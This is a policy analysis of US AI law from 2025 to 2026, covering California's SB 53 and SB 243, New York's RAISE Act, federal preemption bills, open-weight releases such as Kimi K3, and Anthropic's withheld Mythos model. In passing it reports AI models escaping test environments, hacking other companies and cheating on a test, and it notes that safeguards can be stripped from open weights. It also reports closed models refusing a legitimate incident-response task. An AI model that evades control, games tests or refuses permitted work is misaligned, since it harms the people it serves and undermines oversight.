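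Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The law keeps the vetoed bill's threshold for a frontier model, more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, but now counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It replaces the cost condition with a revenue threshold, so the heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model of any size and face only the lighter duties.

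The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
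- evaded the control of its developer or user

It disregards information a model gives out if the public could already find much the same elsewhere, so it focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could do with existing tools.

This definition leaves out harm that accumulates. If the same chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, that would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, because the deaths would not have happened in one incident or come from a listed danger.

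Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all these requirements.

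Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives substantial help with making a pathogen, and that its safeguards block most but not all such requests. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, knowing that the attorney general could sue over an imminent threat. Under SB 53, it must describe its assessment and follow its own framework, and it may release the model if that framework allows it.

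The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a federal draft, notes that the states' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death or injury. An important exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state about the theft of a frontier model's parameters if no one has yet been harmed, as SB 1047 would have. Reports of near misses are the most useful kind for a danger that may strike only once, so this was probably a larger concession than the loss of the shutdown duty.

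### Chatbots and children in the same session

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom decided on two bills about chatbots that act as friends or confidants. Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers had made regulating these chatbots urgent. He signed one, SB 243, which requires operators to make clear that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

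Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating and engaging in sexual conversation. He said he shared the bill's aim but feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. His fear had some basis, since no developer can show that a language model will never produce a given kind of sentence. The legislature could perhaps have addressed this concern by requiring companies to take reasonable care instead.

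| Bill | Harm it addressed | Central duty | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | catastrophe | withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | veto |
| SB 53 (2025) | catastrophe | publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | signature |
| SB 243 (2025) | harm from companion chatbots | disclose that the chatbot is artificial and have a suicide procedure | signature |
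| AB 1064 (2025) | harm to children from the same products | withhold a chatbot capable of listed harms | veto |

Newsom's decisions tracked the kind of duty a bill imposed more closely than whether it addressed present or future harms. He signed the bills that required companies to disclose information and adopt procedures, and vetoed the ones that could keep a product off the market, whether they were meant to protect children now or future populations. Of the two he signed, SB 243, which addresses present harms, is stronger in one respect because an injured user can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's safety duties. That difference makes sense because a person harmed by a chatbot can be identified and can sue now, while no one can yet sue over a catastrophe that may never happen.

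### New York, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote

New York went through the same two steps as California, but within one bill. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with rules close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and allowed fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The rules take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since followed with a law built on the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

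Congress nearly blocked these state laws before they were passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The bar would have preempted, or overridden, state laws without putting any federal rules in their place. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote the bar as a condition for federal broadband money, to get it past the Senate's budget rules.

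The bar would have applied to laws on both present harms and future risks, and it united their supporters against it. Opponents included child-safety groups, state attorneys general, musicians, Republican governors and organisations concerned mainly with catastrophe. Some groups already worked on both kinds of problem. Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, began in 2020 as a student campaign against the use of algorithms in pretrial detention decisions.

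A late compromise might have divided the opponents of a federal bar on state AI laws. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year bar that exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI unduly, but did not exempt frontier laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal after a day because she thought the exceptions were too weak to protect children, and she moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July. Blackburn's stated concern was present harm, but her decision probably also saved SB 53 and the RAISE Act, two bills not yet law that mattered to people worried about catastrophe.

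The alliance was mainly defensive. Both camps wanted states to keep their power to legislate, but SB 53 and AB 1064 had different sponsors, and neither camp made its support for one bill depend on the other.

### Preemption in 2026

President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them, except those on child safety. Then Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after April among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

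Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the first serious federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026. It combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws, as Roll Call reported. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, expected state rules on companion chatbots to survive, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois might not. The draft would have kept state protections against a present harm while replacing those against future risks with a federal version. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

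Groups focused on catastrophe still found it useful to appeal to present harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, in a story carried by ArcaMax, praised the draft's attention to catastrophe but opposed preemption because state laws did "far more for Americans on issues like child safety and consumer protections". If DLA Piper's reading was correct, the draft would have left much of the child-safety law he had in mind in place.

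In July Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the narrower FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation says this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally letting states regulate how AI is deployed and used. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Meanwhile, Anthropic was promoting its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would preempt some state laws and let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

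By December the leading proposals no longer called for overriding stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None is law, and only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Each would provide for evaluations of advanced models and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous ones.

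### Which horizon the federal bills address

All three measures mainly address future risks. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It also restores the "single incident" condition, which the June draft left out. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

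MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which goes further than SB 1047, which left the first judgement to the developer. Schiff (2026) writes of an "existential threat to humankind" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, but he addresses near-term harms in separate legislation. He and the Republican John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which Curtis' office presents as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.

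The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan for private assessors and suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them faster and more independently. SAFE would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the first bill to directly address pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress without stopping it.

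SAFE comes closest to covering both present harms and future risks in its liability rule, which makes developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company could use the rule now, without waiting for a catastrophe. The rule would probably not help a teenager harmed by a chatbot, because the teenager is a user and not a third party. It would probably not help a job applicant ranked by an employer's software either, because the software worked as intended.

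Congress is thus considering much of what Newsom rejected in 2024. A separate July bill, which the office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) calls the AI Kill Switch Act, would even restore the shutdown duty. The main change since 2024 is in the evidence. Jacobs, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), justifies SAFE by pointing to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, whereas Wiener could cite only forecasts of such behaviour.

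SAFE's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a destructive swarm of agents. State legislators may act sooner. California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI on 7 December, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

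## Open model weights: present benefits against a release that cannot be undone

The American bills on frontier models mostly govern what a developer does before release or while running a model on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

In July 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. Two years later, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, prompted officials in Washington to reconsider. Openness does both good and harm now and may do both later, though the choice is often described as one between present benefits and future dangers.

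### Both sides on both horizons

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to another company. A start-up can adapt such a model without paying to train one, and academics can study its inner workings without a laboratory's permission. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes these benefits and adds that open weights make it much easier for outsiders to test a model for discrimination.

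The clearest present harm is sexual imagery. Making a convincing fake nude used to take time and skill with editing software. Now it takes an open image model and a few photographs of the victim, who is most often a woman or a teenager. NTIA cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model whose training data included images of child abuse and which can generate such images directly. Closed models have also produced sexual deepfakes, including the images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, but the company running a closed model can block further requests. Nobody can do that once people have a model on their own computers. Europe's new ban on "nudifier" apps has the same limit because it applies to the companies that sell them but not to the copies people already have.

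A future model could guide a novice through making a pathogen or attacking a power grid. If its weights were open, someone could remove its refusals and use it with nobody watching.

The later benefit of open weights is a check on concentrated power. If a handful of companies own the only capable models, they decide who may use them and at what price. NTIA was cautious about how much open weights would help, because training a leading model costs so much. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while officials had requested $2.6 billion over six years for a national computing resource for researchers. NTIA thought open weights would increase competition more among products built on the models than among the companies that train them. It also thought they might make the industry look more competitive than it was.

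Even someone who cares only about the present has to weigh the benefits of open weights to users such as hospitals against the harm to victims of deepfakes. People concerned only with the future face a similar choice, between the risk that open weights help someone make a pathogen and the risk that closed weights help a company gain a monopoly.

### NTIA's marginal-risk test

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for the report, and NTIA received 332 public comments. It chose to measure marginal risk, which it defined by three conditions. A risk or benefit counted only if:

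1. it is greater with open weights than with a closed model of the same kind
2. it is greater than with other technology, such as search engines or AI models below the order's size limit
3. it comes from future open models, over and above the ones already in circulation

NTIA wanted to compare the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights with the marginal benefits, worked out in the same way. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, other open models and existing technology such as search engines. For example, an open model that can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium adds little risk if a search engine can find the same explanation, or if a closed model gives it to anyone who asks cleverly. If an earlier open model already gives it, a ban on the new one would come too late.

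The test keeps regulators from blaming open models for dangers that would exist without them. Its weakness is that each release can raise the baseline for judging the next. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them pass, and after ten releases the public has a model that would have failed if it had been released first. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another.

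Applying the test to sexual deepfakes, NTIA found that open models had increased the harm compared with both closed models and older tools, one of the clearest findings in its report. But the executive order covered only models with tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA left out those with fewer than 10 billion, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million. The order's definition was written with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control in mind, so it excluded the best-documented harm from open weights. NTIA acknowledged this gap and still discussed the harm, but restrictions on large models would have done nothing to reduce it.

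The evidence on weapons was much thinner. According to NTIA, no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect on cyberattacks might be better phishing emails. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, might have helped attackers steal login details, but NTIA doubted that most hackers would bother to replace tools that already worked. It considered AI agents too immature for a meaningful discussion of loss of control. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

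### What would have triggered action

NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose measurable indicators, set a threshold and prepare possible responses. Fixed thresholds would also deal with the problem of a moving baseline, because officials would judge each model by what people can do with it, even if it improves only slightly on the last one.

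The report's appendix gives an example for the risk that AI helps somebody build a weapon. The response depends on how much training the person still needs and how hard it is to get the materials:

| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
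| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
| Specialist supplier, light rules | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | no action |
| Specialist supplier, strict rules | models | models | no action | no action |

In NTIA's illustrative grid, "models" means restricting certain classes of open weights and access to closed models, and "fine-tuning" means controlling the data with which customers may retrain a closed model. Under the grid, the government never restricts a model that helps only people with doctorates. If the materials are already under strict control and a hobbyist could still build the weapon, restricting models is the only response left. NTIA left the real thresholds to specialists.

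The scheme depended on advance warning. Closed models usually gain an ability first, and NTIA called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". Officials could test the best closed models to learn which abilities open models were likely to gain, and act before anyone released an open model that had them. NTIA admitted that without better testing, evidence of a danger might arrive only after people had downloaded the model.

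### The case for earlier limits

In its comment to NTIA, MIRI (2024) argued that developers should publish model weights only if they can be confident that the weights will not cause significant harm. It accepted that existing models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and that open access helped outside researchers study and reduce the risks, but it wanted to set a precedent for stronger models.

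MIRI's main reason was that no test can show what a model is unable to do. Users keep finding prompting methods and tools that get more out of a model than its developer did. They can also fine-tune it on dangerous material for a fraction of the original training cost, and a developer that misjudges an open release cannot undo it.

This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers as models become stronger, but MIRI set the burden so high that perhaps nobody could meet it. MIRI itself said that ruling out dangerous abilities was not feasible, so in practice its rule would stop the release of any model strong enough to worry about. NTIA instead wanted significant evidence of danger before restricting anything. Without good evidence, MIRI's rule would block a release that NTIA's would allow, so the dispute is mostly about whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release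 a dangerous one.

### Whether anyone built the monitoring

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured fairly directly how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. In cyber skills, it matched a Claude model from February 2026. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in cyber skills. In 2024, even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of severe risks from AI, had estimated a lag of about two years.

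Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and calls the government's testing "slow and sporadic". Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. He considers CAISI underfunded even for its present duties and thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

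NTIA's thresholds are harder to find. CAISI's published assessments score and compare models, but they do not specify what score would lead the government to act. In its evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI also describes its tasks mainly in terms of foreign competition, security flaws and foreign influence. NTIA had wanted indicators of social harm as well, such as measurements of racial bias.

### Kimi K3 and the open letter

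Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, scores near the top of industry benchmarks and costs far less than its competitors.

This time the testing was quick, and on 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a small company network with no active defenders,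 K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

American companies already sold models that were better at hacking, and the testers had measured those models with their safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, a company can refuse a request or ban a customer. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, even on Moonshot's terms. After Moonshot released the weights, which TechInformed confirmed, nobody could add better safeguards to every copy.

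Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived the idea of putting several Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign organisations. The department had considered this a year earlier. Officials feared a crippling cyberattack and the loss of America's lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice called distillation. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, noted that China's government was itself apparently considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open weights.

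The industry answered on 24 July in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on its website. The signatories, who did not mention China, argued that open weights spread the economic gains of AI, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let defenders use tools as good as the attackers'. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can reliably trace or recall modified copies. They still opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions".

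Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, and Amazon appears on the longer list that Microsoft later posted. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier laboratory to decline.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never asked for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter mainly because he doubted that wide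 access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. The signatories had argued almost entirely from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

Everybody in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, open or closed. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president says in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that Chinese models could push prices down. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public, so cheap open ones threatened its margins. OpenAI was in the same position but signed the letter anyway. Forlini suggests it may have feared officials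 deciding which models a company may offer. Signing also required little of the companies, since the letter makes requests of policymakers and does not commit any signatory to publish its own weights.

These interests are a reason to check the arguments rather than dismiss them. Amodei's proposals would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, for instance, but the ban he argued against would have protected the company more directly. The letter's claim that openness brings scrutiny is true only if somebody examines the models. Microsoft announced that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but Just Security found that Microsoft's documentation now says models the company does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves evaluation to customers.

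### How Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Supporters of openness could point to a break-in that July at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. The intruder was an AI system, later traced to OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what happened when its staff investigated.

Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work. After the refusals, the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. It helped them do in hours what would usually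 take days, and the passwords and keys in the log never left the company.

The story is true, with some qualifications. Hugging Face's own monitoring had already detected the attack before GLM-5.2 helped the company understand it. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, although it said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed providers could fix part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, but those teams would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company during a crisis.

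GLM-5.2 is dangerous for much the same reason that it was useful, and an attacker could have had the same model that week. CAISI found that the model's safeguards permit help with developing attacks, and its full assessment adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass them.

### What Washington has decided since

The administration retreated from a ban, at least for now, after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays New York Times reporting. In August officials completed a voluntary framework under which companies submit advanced models to the government before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework's terms do not restrict open models after release, and that talks on the use of Chinese models were continuing separately.

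*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that no new Entity List action had followed by mid-October. Another listing might not have achieved much, since Z.ai was already on the list under its former name, Zhipu, and Hugging Face still ran GLM-5.2. Congress has concentrated on the government's own purchases. One House bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and a Senate defence bill would set similar rules for the Pentagon. Neither had become law by mid-October.

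In November the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). These rules may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they do not affect K3. A closed model is far easier to stop. In June the Commerce Department had required an export licence for two of Anthropic's closed models, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

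American policy on published weights thus remains close to what NTIA advised in 2024, but with a much shorter runway.

### Open weights with some knowledge removed

A developer could also weaken a model's dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. NTIA thought this might work, but found that researchers did not yet understand well how different safeguards compare. Amodei pointed to recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

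Suppose a developer has published a model that completes 30% of the tasks on a hacking test (the figures here are invented). Its next model would complete 90%, but removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowers the score to 80%, which reverses only a sixth of the increase. The failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, which may matter to an attacker with one particular target, but an attacker who will accept any vulnerable target can move on to the next. By NTIA's test, the concern is the 50-point gain over an open model already in circulation.

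A real removal might well achieve no more than that, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find the mistakes in a large program has learned most of what it needs to exploit them, and no developer would remove that ability from a coding model.

Removing knowledge from a model is harder to reverse than training it to refuse. Refusal training leaves the ability in place, and users can strip out the refusals cheaply, whereas somebody has to supply missing knowledge. But attack material is not scarce, and fine-tuning costs far less than training, so a determined group could probably restore some of the lost ability. Removing the knowledge would also take the same ability away from defenders who run the model themselves.

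### Tiered release and the case against precaution

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. NTIA described staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access while watching for problems, and structured access, in which only vetted researchers get the weights. Amodei would test only the most capable models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would make access to the American market depend on passing tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, wherever a model comes from. MIRI pointed to research on models that run only on approved chips or that resist harmful fine-tuning.

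A tiered system would let developers publish weaker models freely and require tests above a certain level of capability. If a model failed, its developer could still offer it through its own servers, where safeguards work, and could share the weights with approved researchers. The tests would have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and retrained it, because attackers will use that version. Small image models would need a separate rule, because a tier based on general capability would exempt them, as the 2023 order did, even though they cause the best-documented harm.

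Moonshot in effect released K3 in stages, offering the model online 11 days before the date set for the weights. That gave CAISI and AISI time to run a few cyber tests, but research into a model's effects on society requires weeks, months or sometimes years, according to a source NTIA quotes.

The main objection to any such precaution is that it binds only the developers who accept it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the world's most capable open-weight model at the time, on 16 June, and Moonshot planned to publish a stronger one within six weeks. Had Z.ai held GLM-5.2 back, attackers would have waited about that long for something better. The delay would have prevented only the harm done in those six weeks, and Hugging Face would have had to investigate its break-in with a weaker model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks China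 might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

NTIA had other reasons for holding off on restrictions. Banning releases would have cut off the research that shows whether releases are dangerous, and might have driven talent and investment to more permissive countries. Some commenters on its inquiry believed that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech.

These objections to withholding a model are strongest when others are about to match it. They are much weaker when the model is far ahead of every other open model, because the developer's decision then largely determines when attackers get a new ability.

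## Holding back finished models and findings

A developer that keeps a finished model on its own servers can decide who uses it and when. In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known decision to hold back a model. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

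By then two young computer scientists from Brown University had trained a copy of the same size, for about $50,000, and put it online. OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. A successful delay would leave little misuse to find, so this alone doesn't prove that the fear was exaggerated. But the copy had been available since August and seems to have done little harm either. GPT-2 was probably not good enough for propagandists to bother with. The delay had few drawbacks. Researchers had to wait to study the full model, but OpenAI had no product to sell and got a great deal of publicity.

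### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give defenders access to the model, reports that Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. It also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

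Anthropic wanted defenders to start repairs before such abilities spread, and it wanted safeguards against misuse in place before it sold the model to everyone.

The launch partners were eleven large American organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose. They're Already Drowning* (2026) points out that thousands of companies, municipalities, hospitals and infrastructure operators did not. They would receive better-patched software from their suppliers, but not the tool that found the flaws. A hospital with custom software that no partner maintained would not get those patches either. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not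 been well represented in the first group.

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its most capable model. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, though credits cost a company less to provide than their list price. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. So the programme also introduced the model to some very large customers.

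It was also good publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, withholding the model gained defenders no time, because attackers already had equally good tools. The evidence from the spring is mostly against him. According to Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026), published on 22 May, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. Anthropic chose these examples, but other organisations produced the results.

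A competitor reached comparable ability within about five months. Kimi K3 was still well behind in July, but on 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached what the company calls "critical" cyber ability, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Provided the limits hold, this approach denies ordinary customers much less than withholding the whole model would.

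### The race between repair and attack

Withholding a model like Mythos helps only if defenders repair flaws before attackers gain the same ability. For any one flaw:

repair time = finding + checking + reporting + patching + installing

The delay protects people from that flaw if the repair takes less time than attackers must wait. Mythos greatly shortened the first step, finding the flaw, but did much less to shorten the others. Anthropic said in May that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Suppose, using invented figures for the other steps, that finding a flaw takes a day, checking and reporting it take three weeks, and users take another six weeks to install the patch. The repair then takes about 11 weeks, which is too slow if attackers catch up in nine weeks but fast enough if they need six months.

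In practice, flaws also wait in a queue, because the model finds them faster than people can check them. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, shows how long the queue has become (Anthropic, 2026). Its figures cover all Claude models, not only Mythos.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
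| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the outside review. The dashboard covers a year of discoveries, and at that year's average pace the firms would need about five more years to review the rest. Anthropic says it also knows of many confirmed flaws that nobody has had time to report, and a list of those would be very valuable to anyone who stole it.

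Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck judges the record even more harshly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives his count from Anthropic's ledger, the public register behind the dashboard. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity found 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported. About 4% of the total were marked fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he adds that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September.

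Anthropic had not answered Poireault's questions when his article appeared. The nearest thing to a reply is its dashboard, which counts 629 patches, or about 12% of the flaws reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a small German trade site, explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, and that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Many reports are recent, and maintainers conventionally have 90 days before anyone publishes the details. But Anthropic had already given that explanation in May, when 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported had patches, and had said it expected many more soon. Six months later, the great majority of reported flaws were still open.

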